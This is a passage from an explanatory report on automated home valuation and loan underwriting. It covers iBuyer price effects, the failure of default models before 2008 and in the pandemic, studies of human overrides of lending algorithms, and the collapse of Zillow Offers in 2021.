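Part of the problem may be the estimate from the records, which implies that a 4.88% share raises prices by almost 7%. Two other studies found smaller effects. Harrison, Seiler and Yang (2024), in *The Impact of iBuyers on Housing Market Dynamics*, estimate that iBuyers raise local prices by up to 2.8%. *Dance with Algorithms*, which uses national Zillow data and compares places that iBuyers entered at different times, estimates a 4.1% rise. It also found that homes took about 2.7 days longer to sell, whereas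 Buchak and colleagues found faster sales.

An iBuyer that raises local prices also affects its own valuations, because its AVM learns from nearby sales. If it then stops buying, prices may lose some of that support while it still has homes to sell. None of these studies measured what happens to prices when an iBuyer leaves.

### What the records suggest about Zillow's exit

Zillow closed its home-buying business in November 2021, almost three years after these records end. In their 2022 revision, Buchak and colleagues decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded so aggressively, but argue that their model predicted losses for any iBuyer that did so in 2021. In June of that year, the typical home found a buyer in under 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier, though June 2020 came soon after the first lockdowns, which probably exaggerates the contrast.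 When ordinary sales are this fast, an iBuyer's speed is worth little to sellers, and the owners who still accept its offers are mostly those whose homes it has overvalued. In the model, about 80% of the homes that look good to the iBuyer in such a market have the hidden fault. Other iBuyers appear to have bought fewer homes in late 2021, as the model implies they should have, while Zillow kept expanding.

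Amit Seru, another co-author, had been more specific in December 2021. He said that Zillow entered the market late, bought unusual homes that its model could not value well, and bid more than the model's estimate for standard ones (Kiger, 2021, *Flip Flop*). Buying unusual homes would expose Zillow to adverse selection, but bidding above the estimate is an overlay, which would have cost money even with a perfect model. Seru also argued that errors on standard homes cancel out across a large portfolio, but shared errors do not.

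Neither account rests on Zillow's own 2021 purchases, and both leave out the possibility that shared error caused most of the losses. Both problems were hard to see in that year's sales figures. In August 2021 the property analyst Mike DelPrete reported in *iBuyers* that the median gain on homes iBuyers resold had reached a record 8.1%, up from 4.7% in 2020. He also saw signs that the companies had abandoned their strict pricing of 2020 to buy as many homes as possible. Rising prices alone can produce large gains, since a home that appreciates by 1.5% a month gains about 4.6% in three months. The median also left out homes that the companies had bought that summer and still owned.

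## Lending studies: how automated underwriting performs and when its predictions fail

Sales records can't show how an iBuyer would have done with human buyers instead of software, because each company chose both its methods and its homes. Car lending provides a cleaner test. In 2013, one of the ten largest US car lenders began using automated underwriting alongside its human underwriters and randomly assigned each loan application to one or the other.

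### Software against human underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) covers about 2 million loan applications from 4,000 dealerships in 40 states. Each application had a 50% chance of going to underwriting software instead of a human underwriter, and about 140,000 became loans. Since the software and the human underwriters received similar applicants, any difference in results should come from their decisions.

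The human-underwritten loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the software's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a 10.2% improvement. The software's loans were also 1.6 points less likely to default, a 6.8% reduction. These figures imply that more than a fifth of the human-underwritten loans defaulted, so many of these borrowers were risky. Part of the extra profit came from the software charging interest rates about 0.44 points higher.

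The software's advantage was largest on the riskiest borrowers. Its loans earned 4.1 points more than human-underwritten loans among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, and 1.9 points more among the quarter with the highest. The gap was also larger for borrowers with more debt relative to income and for loans whose outcomes were, by one measure, harder to predict. According to the abstract of the published *Rise of the Machines*, the two methods perform similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but humans do worse on riskier and more complex ones.

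This looks like the opposite of the iBuyer records, where the companies did worst on the homes that were hardest to price, but the experiment compared the lender's software with staff who received the same applications from the same dealers, whereas an iBuyer buys from an owner who knows the house. The experiment shows that the software made better decisions than the staff, but not that its predictions were right or that it protected the lender from borrowers who had information it lacked.

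Incentives explain some of the gap. The lender required an exception and a higher rate for high-risk borrowers whose loans exceeded 125% of the car's value. Just below that threshold, where underwriters could still win risky borrowers with competitive rates, the software's profit advantage grew to 7.5 points.

All of these figures are averages per loan. A method that sets higher prices may win fewer loans, and the lender's total profit depends on both the price and the number of loans. The experiment also took place at one lender in a stable economy, so it provides little evidence about how the methods would perform in a recession.

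### The subprime mortgage models

The best-known failure of default models came in a less stable period. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) studied US subprime mortgages made between 1997 and 2006. Over those years, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitized, or sold to investors who held them through bonds, rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

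Their explanation depends on the difference between hard and soft information. Hard information, such as a credit score, is something an outsider can check. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by interviewing the borrower or reading the file closely, such as a sign that the borrower may soon lose his or her job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. Collecting it takes time and money. A lender that keeps the loan bears the loss on a default, so it has a reason to collect soft information. A lender that plans to sell the loan has little reason to, because investors can't verify soft information and so won't pay extra for it. Borrowers with the same score and down payment then become riskier on average, because lenders no longer use soft information to reject those more likely to default.

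Interest rates moved as this account predicts. In 1997, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the home's value) explained about 3% of the variation in rates on new loans. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were using much less other information.

To test how this affected predictions, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans on average. The model used the borrower's credit score, the loan-to-value ratio, the interest rate, the loan type and whether the borrower had documented income and assets. They then used it to predict the share of later loans that would default within two years.

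The model underestimated defaults for every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error grew over time. It predicted that about 6.1% of loans made in 2004 would default, but 13.9% did. Some loans made in 2006 had less than two years of history when the data ended in May 2008, so the true error for that year was probably larger than the one in the table.

| Percentage points by which actual defaults exceeded the prediction | Loans made in 2005 | Loans made in 2006 |
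|---|---|---|
| Model fitted once, to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Model refitted on all loans up to the previous year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted model that also includes the later change in house prices | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting helped, but a real lender could not have refitted so quickly, because the two-year outcomes of 2004 loans were not complete until 2006. The last row also uses the actual change in house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender knew in advance. Falling prices therefore explain part of the miss on 2005 and 2006 loans, about 40% in one year and 60% in the other. They can't explain the misses on loans from 2004 or earlier, because national house prices were still rising during those loans' first two years.

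Prediction errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. For 2006 loans, a score 70 points higher reduced the error by about a third. From 2003 onwards, errors were also larger on loans with little documentation, where a loan officer's judgement matters most, even though those borrowers lived in much the same ZIP codes as borrowers with full documentation. Rajan and colleagues repeated the test on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, when lenders still sold relatively few, and found an average error close to zero.

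Rating agencies used similar models to rate the bonds. In November 2007 Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%, after investors had bought the bonds.

### Models that failed without securitization

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, found that default models did not start working again after private securitization of mortgages collapsed in 2008, so securitization can't be the whole explanation. They used servicing records for millions of mortgages of all kinds, including loans that lenders kept. For each year from 2004 to 2016, they fitted a model to that year's loans and used it to predict defaults in all 13 years, giving 169 combinations. The table shows some of the results for home-purchase loans, using a standard logistic regression.

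| Model fitted to loans made in | Tested on loans made in | Actual default rate | Predicted defaults compared with actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2007 | 11.8% | 37% too few |
| 2015 | 2007 | 11.8% | More than 84% too few |
| 2007 | 2008 | 8.4% | 12% too many |
| 2007 | 2015 | 1.4% | 363% too many |
| 2012 | 2013 | 1.8% | 5% too many |
| 2012 | 2016 | 1.8% | 20% too few |

The predictions were good only when conditions stayed much the same. A model fitted to the worst year was also badly wrong. It implied a default rate of about 6.6% for 2015 loans, more than four times the actual rate. A lender that used it would have lost business by refusing or overcharging many people who would have repaid.

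Perfect economic forecasts would have reduced the model's errors but not eliminated them. When Kiefer and Mayock added the actual later changes in house prices, mortgage rates and unemployment, the version fitted to 2006 loans still predicted 12% too few defaults on 2007 home-purchase loans and 32% too few on refinancings. The effect of a small down payment had also changed. In 2007, a borrower who put nothing down was about 18 percentage points more likely to default than one who put down more than 40%, but in 2016 the difference was only 0.9 points.

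A random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the votes of many decision trees (2,000 in this case), usually did worse than the regression. The comparison is a little unfair because the forest counted a loan as a default only if at least 70% of the trees voted that way. Kiefer and Mayock tuned that threshold on loans from 2004, and a fixed threshold is likely to misjudge total defaults when default rates change. Still, nothing in the results suggests that a more flexible model would have predicted what happened in 2007. Training on a mixture of good and bad years made the regression more stable but had little effect on the forest.

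Kiefer and Mayock see their results as a challenge to the securitization explanation. They show that models can fail without securitization, but they don't rule it out as a cause before 2008, and the economy alone can't easily explain the contrast between documented and undocumented loans. Elul (2015) adds some support for the explanation in *Securitization and Mortgage Default*, finding that privately securitized loans did worse than similar loans that lenders kept. But the gap was widest for prime mortgages, not the subprime loans at the centre of the argument. Changes in lenders' behaviour and changes in the economy probably both caused the models to fail.

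### Applicants the lender refused

A lender's own records can also mislead it when the economy has not changed, because they contain no repayment outcomes for the applicants it refused.

Suppose 1,000 people with the same credit score apply for the $10,000 loan from the theory section, on which the lender breaks even at a default rate of about 9.1%. Only some have steady jobs. Loan officers learn which ones by talking to the applicants, but nobody records it.

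| Applicants | Number | Would default if they got a loan | Approved by loan officers | Defaults the lender sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 600 | 4% | 600 | 24 |
| Unsteady job | 400 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10.4% | 700 | 44 |

The lender fits a model to the 700 loans and finds that people with this score default 6.3% of the time. A back-test on those loans gives the same figure. The lender then replaces its loan officers with the model, which approves everyone with this score because 6.3% is below the cutoff. The lender expects a profit of about $185,000 on 1,000 loans. The true default rate is 10.4%, so the lender loses about $86,000.

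The simplest remedy is to lend to a few of the refused applicants at random and track whether they repay. In this example, 50 such loans would produce about ten defaults, while the model would predict three, and the test would cost the lender about $36,000. Credit bureau records are cheaper and can show whether a refused applicant borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but that loan may have had different terms.

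Lenders eventually discover that a model is too optimistic because borrowers default, but it is harder to discover that a model is too cautious. If the model wrongly gives a group of good borrowers a 12% chance of default, the lender rejects them all and never sees them repay, so it has no evidence of the error.

An iBuyer has nearly the opposite problem. It can look up what a home sold for after the owner refused its offer, but its back-tests don't show which owners would have accepted one.

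### Borrowers and brokers who adapt

Once borrowers know the rule, some change what the model measures without changing their risk of default. Suppose borrowers with a score of 620 default 8% of the time and those with 610 default 11% of the time. A lender that approves everyone with a score of 620 or higher makes about $72 on each loan at the cutoff. If half of its new borrowers at 620 would have scored 610 but paid off a credit card for a month to raise their scores, the default rate at the cutoff rises to 9.5% and the lender loses $27 on each of those loans.

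Something like this happened with subprime mortgages around the real cutoff of 620, above which a loan was easier to sell to investors. Jansen and colleagues cite a study by Keys and others that found a surge in loans just above 620, with higher default rates. The published version of the subprime study by Rajan and colleagues similarly argues that lenders had a reason to make loans that scored well on the information investors could see, even if other facts about the borrower were worse.

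The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical relationship that holds under one set of rules may not hold after the rules change, because people respond to the rules. A default model used to decide who gets credit is one such rule, so people may respond to it too.

Score manipulation by borrowers can't account for the model's misses. Rajan and colleagues checked whether people had inflated their credit scores before applying, in which case the scores should have fallen soon afterwards. Such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, but the model's misses were largest among those with low scores.

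### Car and business loans in the pandemic

The 2020 pandemic exposed automated underwriting to a shock that was absent from its training data. In *When Models Fail*, Khoei (2025) compared automated and human underwriting at the finance companies of Nissan and Volkswagen. At certain credit scores (720 for Nissan, 660 and 700 for Volkswagen), the chance that software rather than a person would decide on an application jumped. Borrowers just above and just below these cutoffs are otherwise very similar, so comparing them works as a rough experiment.

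Before the pandemic, the two methods had similar default rates. This fits the car-lending experiment, since these borrowers had fairly good credit. Among loans made after the pandemic began, the automated ones were 14.3 percentage points more likely to default within three years.

The direction of that result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of loans in the sample defaulted within three years, and crossing a cutoff raised the chance of automated underwriting by only about 8 percentage points. The method therefore multiplies any difference in defaults at the cutoff, and any error in measuring it, more than tenfold.

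Loan terms help to explain the gap. The loans that people approved became smaller and shorter relative to automated loans, with lower loan-to-value ratios. Khoei suggests that human underwriters expected layoffs in the industries the pandemic had hit and realised that government relief had inflated credit scores. The gap narrowed later, probably because the lenders updated their models with new data.

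Khoei also compared lenders that had automated all of their underwriting with lenders that still used some people. After the pandemic began, defaults rose more at the fully automated lenders, mainly among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or high loan-to-value ratios. These are broadly the borrowers for whom the software had the greatest advantage in the randomized experiment. Both studies can be right, since software may handle complicated files better than people do as long as conditions resemble the past. But Khoei's comparison was not randomized, and fully automated lenders may differ from the others in ways that affected defaults in 2020.

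Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz (2025), in *Models behaving badly*, studied an online platform for small-business loans in March 2020. Demand for loans doubled, but most of the lenders sharply cut or halted their lending as the month went on. According to Ben-David and colleagues, they probably did so because they feared their models were no longer calibrated. A lender that stops lending avoids bad loans, but it also turns away good customers when they most need credit.

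### One lender's record up to 2026

Few lenders publish how their loans performed against the model's forecast. Upstart, a US company that uses AI to approve and price personal loans, publishes some of this information for each quarter's loans. In an amended report for the quarter ending in June 2026, it said it expected loans from five quarters to earn less than the target it set when it made them. They were the four quarters from April 2023 to March 2024 and the last quarter of 2024. The figures exclude its smallest loans.

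Four of the five groups were consecutive. A run of misses in the same direction suggests a shared error, whether from the model or from an economy worse than the company had assumed.

Upstart's letter on its 2025 results reports that the eight quarterly groups of loans before the fourth quarter of that year beat US Treasury bonds by an average of 7.09 percentage points, and that each group beat them by at least 6.23 points. Three of the five groups that missed their target are among these eight. Both results can be true because the comparison with Treasuries measures whether investors were rewarded for the risk, while the comparison with the target measures whether the model's forecast was right. A loan can miss its forecast and still make money if its interest rate is high enough.

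Comparing returns with the target is a better test of the model than comparing them with Treasuries, because a wide margin over Treasuries could come from good predictions or just from high interest rates. The newest loans in the comparison were only months old at the end of 2025, so much of their return must still have been a forecast.

The same forecasting error can hurt some investors more than others. Bonds backed by loans usually come in classes, and the lowest class absorbs losses first. Suppose a $100 million pool of loans is expected to lose $10 million, and a $5 million class of notes takes any losses between $12 million and $17 million. If the pool loses $16 million, investors in that class lose 80% of their money, while investors in the classes above it lose nothing. When the rating agency KBRA reviewed Upstart's securitizations using data as of January 2026, it downgraded one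 class because it expected the holders to lose most of their principal within a year. It upgraded others, whose protection against losses had grown.

### How a bad loan differs from a bad house

Bad loans can take years to show up in default rates. In the car-lending experiment, human underwriters' loans just below the 125% line eventually performed much worse than the software's. The extra gap in defaults at the line was 0.4 percentage points after one year and 1.6 points after 18 months, neither of which was distinguishable from zero. It grew to 4.3 points after two years and 8 points after three.

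A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month would have made 24,000 before a problem like that became clear. An iBuyer that buys 1,000 homes a month and resells them in about four months would own about 4,000 when the first results came in. The iBuyer may still have more money at risk, because 4,000 homes at $370,000 each cost about $1.5 billion, while 24,000 loans of $10,000 total $240 million. A mortgage lender would make several billion dollars of loans during the same two-year delay.

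A lender's gains from good surprises are also limited, because the best possible outcome is that every borrower repays. When house prices rise by 10%, an iBuyer's homes are worth 10% more, so a good market can make up for a bad one if the company survives. On the $10,000 loan above, a lender that expects 5% of borrowers to default expects to earn $270 a loan, and would earn $600 if none did. If defaults instead exceeded the forecast by 25.5 percentage points, as they did on the 2006 subprime loans, it would lose about $1,410 a loan. The lender would need more than five ordinary years at the same volume to recover that loss.

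## Experiments and records on human override

Jansen and colleagues found that software beat human underwriters in stable conditions, and Khoei found that people did better once the pandemic began. Many firms combine the two by having a model propose a price or a decision that people can override. Whether overrides help or hurt depends largely on what the person knows, how the firm pays them and how many cases they change.

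### Changing one case, vetoing a deal and shifting every price

A reviewer may override the model on a single case because they have information it lacks. In the theory section's example, an iBuyer whose valuation errors have a standard deviation of 6% loses about 1.1% on each home it buys at a 5% discount. If a reviewer also values each home, with errors of the same size that are uncorrelated with the model's, averaging the two estimates cuts the standard deviation to 4.2% and turns the loss into a profit of about 0.25%. But reviewers rely on many of the same recent sales as the model and often see its estimate first, so their errors will be correlated with the model's. The profit disappears once the correlation passes about 0.15.

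A veto is a more limited power, since the reviewer can stop a deal that the software has flagged but can't change its terms. Vetoes suit iBuyers because a mistaken one loses only the profit on one home, about $12,700 at Opendoor's 2025 margin, whereas buying a home that the model overvalued by 42%, at 6% below the model's valuation, loses about $133,000. If every vetoed deal would have produced either a loss of that size or an ordinary profit, vetoes save money as long as at least one in eleven is right. For a lender, a wrong veto also harms an applicant who would have repaid.

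An overlay shifts many outputs at once, so it can correct a shared error that someone reviewing one house at a time would probably miss. It can also introduce such an error, as Zillow's managers allegedly did in 2021 by raising the company's offers.

Overlays are harder to test than case reviews because each is a single decision made under one set of market conditions. Khoei found that interest rates on automated car loans rose during the pandemic relative to rates on loans that people approved, and suggests that lenders charged more because they no longer trusted their models. Defaults on the automated loans still rose, and Khoei thinks the higher rates may have contributed.

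### Measuring the value of an override

The value of a set of overrides is a sum over the cases that people changed:

value = Σ (payoff under the person's choice − payoff under the model's choice)

The difficulty is that only one of the two choices takes place, so the firm often can't observe the payoff under the model's choice.

| What the person did | Payoff under the person's choice | Payoff under the model's choice |
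|---|---|---|
| Approved a loan the model refused | Known once the loan ends | Zero |
| Refused a loan the model approved | Zero | Unknown |
| Cut an offer on a home, and the owner accepted | Known at resale | Known: the same home at the higher price |
| Cut an offer on a home, and the owner refused | Zero | Unknown: the owner might have accepted |

Suppose a loan officer refuses 100 applicants whom the model approved, and the lender gains $600 on a repaid loan and loses $6,000 on a default. If 5% of the applicants would have defaulted, the refusals cost the lender $27,000 in profit. If 14% would have defaulted, the refusals saved it $32,400. The lender's books are the same in both cases. A lender that judges officers only by their visible mistakes will penalize them for bad approvals but not for bad refusals, which teaches them to refuse too often.

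Random test loans, described in the lending section, would reveal the missing payoff, but slowly. With ten such loans, the lender would expect 0.5 defaults in the good case and 1.4 in the bad one, too small a difference to tell which case holds. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) makes the same point about bank credit ratings and proposes, as a minimum test, that ratings after overrides should rank borrowers at least as well as the model's own ratings did. It also quotes a rule that banks must identify overrides and track their performance separately.

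Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, estimated the unseen payoff for a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company's AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then interviews the borrower online for about 30 minutes and makes the decision. The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers set a credit limit of 161,846 yuan and an interest rate of 14.5%, while the AI had recommended 126,947 yuan and 18.2%.

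To estimate what the AI's terms would have earned, Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn credit in proportion to the AI's limit and defaulted equally often. For loans the AI would have refused, they assumed the company would have lent the money to others at the previous month's average rate.

On these assumptions, the officers earned 13,153 yuan a loan and the AI would have earned 12,109. The officers' average gain over the AI was only 0.2% of the amount lent, and they made 43% of the loans less profitable. Even after Chen and colleagues capped the extremes, the effects of the officers' changes ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the amount lent to a gain of 11.4%.

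The average gain is weak evidence that the officers judged risk better than the AI. Their credit limits were 27% larger than the AI's but their profit was only 9% higher, so they may have earned less on each yuan lent. The profit figures also leave out the cost of the interviews. Because the company may not keep records of applicants it refuses, the study can't measure the value of vetoes.

In the study, officers added more value when their notes recorded things the AI couldn't easily know, such as family support or an explanation for a lawsuit. Each of these signs went with a gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent. Signs of conflicts of interest, such as sharing a hometown with the borrower or having fallen behind colleagues in the number of loans approved, went with a loss of 0.6 to 1 point. Signs of fatigue or distrust of the AI, such as working at peak hours or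 asking for data it had already processed, went with a loss of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Any of the larger losses could cancel the officers' average gain.

### An experiment with a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a randomized experiment on human discretion at Credit2B, a service for suppliers that let business customers pay later. Credit2B's neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. On 30 November 2018, about half of 428 suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit and were told to use it when they had private information. The suppliers had almost 500,000 customers between them.

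Among suppliers given the slider, the gap between actual lending and the recommended limits grew by 18% more than in the control group. Their total lending didn't change significantly, because they made many small cuts and a few large increases. Over the next two months, the share of customers' debts that became overdue fell by 13% more than in the control group.

That improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts. The slider made no clear difference for listed companies, or for private ones with accounts, perhaps because the model already had enough information on them. Among customers with many suppliers, the slider made late payment worse. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, since their orders grew by 68% more than the control group's, but the order data don't show which customers placed the extra orders.

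The experiment compares suppliers who had more discretion with suppliers who had less, not people with software. Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the model, and the average loan was 62% away from the recommended limit. An overdue debt is not yet a loss, and two months is too short to see many losses. The software didn't record how suppliers moved the slider, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the lending. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

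The result offers some hope for unusual homes, where a valuation model also has little data. But suppliers learn about a customer through repeated orders and payments. An iBuyer usually deals with an owner once, and the owner has a reason to hide the home's faults.

### Loan officers who changed the data

Staff can still change a model's decisions when overrides are forbidden. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a large European bank where software alone decided who could have a consumer loan. Officers couldn't overrule a refusal, but they could edit the applicant's details and request a new score. Between May 2008 and June 2010, 5,634 officers handled 242,011 applications and requested 442,255 scores, or 1.83 per application. The officers' bonuses depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on defaults.

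In one case, an officer applied for a €4,000 loan for a customer with €23,000 of debts and a monthly income of €1,900. The software rejected the application. The officer changed the recorded income to €1,950 and the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then entered €19,000 for the debts, and the application failed. The officer changed the figure back to €10,000 and made the loan.

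The bank rated applicants from 1 (best) to 24 and at first refused anyone rated worse than 14. In January 2009, worried about the economy, managers in effect applied an overlay by tightening the cutoff to 11, but they left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The officers then made 0.83 more scoring attempts on average than before on applications that first scored 12, which would have passed a month earlier, and this undid part of the tightening.

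At the worst rating the bank accepted, loans that officers had scored more than once defaulted much more often than other loans with the same final rating. If officers had only been correcting honest mistakes, the rescored loans should have defaulted no more often than the others.

| Period | Worst accepted rating | Defaults within a year, one or two attempts | Defaults within a year, more than two attempts |
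|---|---|---|---|
| May–December 2008 | 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| January 2009–June 2010 | 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap was close to zero for loans rated two notches better than the cutoff, where officers had no need to change anything. Defaults were also higher when officers made their changes quickly or reduced the customer's debts and expenses, which are easier to falsify than income. With the $600 gain and $6,000 loss used above, loans with a default rate of 7.09% earn about $132 each and loans with a default rate of 12.15% lose about $202 each, though both groups have the same rating. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that the officers' incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

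The bank's official records kept only the last score for each application, so a review of them would have found no overrides, but one rarely used risk system had stored every attempt.

Pay also affects staff who have open discretion. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a lender that experimentally moved officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. Chen and colleagues found that the opposite change had mixed results at the Chinese lender, which began to count loan quality in its officers' evaluations in July 2024. Conflicts of interest did less damage and private information added more value, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more harm.

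### Recent evidence on reviewing loans

In *Second Opinions* (2026), Woo, Kim and Ryu studied the US platform LendingClub, which sent some borrowers to human reviewers at random after an algorithm priced their loans. They compared borrowers with identical credit profiles in data from 2007 to 2020. Reviewed borrowers paid higher rates, and the size of the reviewers' increase helped predict default beyond the algorithm's prediction.

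A higher rate can cause default by making the loan harder to repay. Woo and colleagues used a 2016 shock to LendingClub's funding to separate this effect from reviewers' ability to spot extra risk, and concluded that the reviewers had mostly spotted extra risk. They also think some of the rate increases may have been plain caution, in which case the platform may have lost some good borrowers to cheaper lenders.

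Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm judged loan applications together. The experiment varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a small number of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The evaluators did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons contradicted each other. Seeing the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but it made their disagreements more accurate. Most of the corrections approved good applicants whom the algorithm would have refused.

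Other evidence is less encouraging. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders that flag uncertain predictions for a person to check, and cites research in which most lender overrides were either no better than random or favoured groups that were already advantaged. It warns that the person may reject a flagged applicant whom the model would correctly have approved. This evidence doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment by Wang and colleagues, since the benefit of a few good corrections can outweigh the harm from many useless ones if each of those does little harm.

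*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a related experiment on investment advice at a European savings bank. A human banker had the final say over an AI's recommendations, and the banker's changes did not make the advice worse.

### Trusting a model too much or too little

People who review a model's output can err by accepting it without much thought or by ignoring it after seeing it fail once. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes early experiments that found both. In some, people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still did better than the human alternative. In others, people without expertise gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Packin (2020) found that American consumers preferred algorithms to human experts for financial decisions, and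 still did after the algorithm had given them bad advice.

Better models may make careless reviewing more common. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs with AI help, and found that those with the better AI put in less effort. An accurate AVM creates the same problem for an iBuyer. If three homes in a hundred have a serious hidden fault, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 97% of the time, and may stop looking closely enough to catch the faulty ones.

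Distrusting a model can also cause losses. A pricing team that uses Model B from the first section and has just lost money on one of its rare 42% errors may start adjusting the estimates that were only 2% off, and will probably make many of them worse.

People sometimes override models for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans. They were more likely to override the AI's most profitable recommendation when an explanation showed that it penalized women or nonwhite borrowers. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. A firm that measures overrides only by profit would count the overrides prompted by these explanations as mistakes, although some may have kept the firm within the law.

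### A review budget

Suppose an iBuyer is about to buy 10,000 homes, of which 300 have a hidden defect that would cost it $40,000 each. A review costs $500 and has a 60% chance of catching a defect in time to avoid the loss. The company can review every home, or only the third that its software flags as risky, which includes two thirds of the defective homes.

| Homes | Cost of reviews | Defects caught | Loss avoided | Net gain |
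|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $5.0 million | 180 | $7.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Flagged third | $1.7 million | 120 | $4.8 million | $3.1 million |
| Other two thirds | $3.3 million | 60 | $2.4 million | −$0.9 million |

A review is worth $24,000 if the home has a defect (60% of $40,000), so it pays for itself only where more than about 2.1% of homes have one. Defects occur in 6% of the flagged homes and 1.5% of the rest, so review pays for itself only among the flagged homes. The gain from selective review therefore depends on how well the flag picks out homes with defects. The company could base the flag on a confidence score if it has checked that low scores go with large errors.

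The gain shrinks quickly when reviewers are careless. If they catch only 40% of the defects, reviewing the flagged homes gains $1.5 million and reviewing every home loses $0.2 million.

Delay may be the larger cost. If the owner of a sound home gives up while waiting, or a reviewer wrongly rejects the home, the company again loses about $12,700. Losing 247 of the 3,133 sound homes in the flagged group, or about 8%, would cancel the whole gain. If the company reviewed every home, losing 173 of the 9,700 sound ones, or 1.8%, would cancel the gain.

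The company also can't expand its review team quickly, so if it plans to rely on people in a crisis, it has to employ them beforehand. Khoei found that car lenders that used both people and software sent only modestly more loans to human underwriters during the pandemic. Those underwriters had little spare time, and hiring was slow.

### What home buyers did in 2021

The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines*, a trade-press article written just after Zillow announced its exit, reports that property companies in 2021 differed in how they divided work between people and software. Orchard, which lent against customers' existing homes and managed their sale, valued homes with software that used public records, an interview with the owner, a virtual tour and photographs. The software handled about 70% of the process, and people did the rest and also stepped in when there were too few comparable sales.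 Orchard's chief executive, Court Cunningham, said the system had to distinguish high-confidence valuations from low-confidence ones. The 30% left to people resembles the flagged third in the example, but it is a share of the valuation process, not necessarily of homes.

At RedfinNow, Redfin's home-buying arm, specialists checked the software's comparable sales before each offer, and licensed inspectors visited each home and scanned it in 3D. Quinn Hawkins, who ran RedfinNow, described these as tasks that humans do very well. RedfinNow made part of its money from extensive renovations, so it needed to know each home's condition to plan the work as well as to price the purchase. The $24,000 calculation therefore understates the value of a visit.

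A person familiar with Zillow told The Real Deal that the company used some pricing specialists and occasionally agents, but relied mostly on its model and removed most human interaction. Its rivals had a reason to stress their human checks that week, and none published figures on how much those checks saved.

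## Two company histories: Zillow Offers and Opendoor

Zillow opened its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, in 2018. It told investors that its years of valuing homes by algorithm gave it an advantage over other iBuyers. In November 2021 it announced that it would close the business. Opendoor, the rival it had been trying to catch, took larger write-downs a year later but stayed in business. Both companies publish accounts, and much more information about Zillow has become public through a shareholder lawsuit, though much of it consists of allegations that no court has tested.

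### Zillow Offers, 2018 to 2021

According to the shareholders' complaint, Zillow aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month but had fallen behind its competitors by early 2021. Judge Thomas Zilly summarized the complaint in an order that is in the papers of the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court that later reviewed it.

Early in 2021, home prices rose faster than Zillow expected, so its resale price forecasts were too low. The homes it sold earned much more than planned, almost 6% of the sale price before interest in the second quarter. But the low forecasts also led to low offers, and Zillow wanted to buy more homes.

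Zillow's home purchases then more than doubled in a single quarter, according to the complaint. Zillow attributed the increase to strong demand from sellers and better pricing models, including a new neural-network version of its home estimate. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

The business came apart in just over two weeks.

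- On 17 October, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop making new purchases for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed it the next day and blamed a backlog of renovations.
- On 31 October, analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many of its homes for less than it had paid.
- On 1 November, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each.
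- On 2 November, Zillow said it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

Zillow's shares fell 32% in two days.

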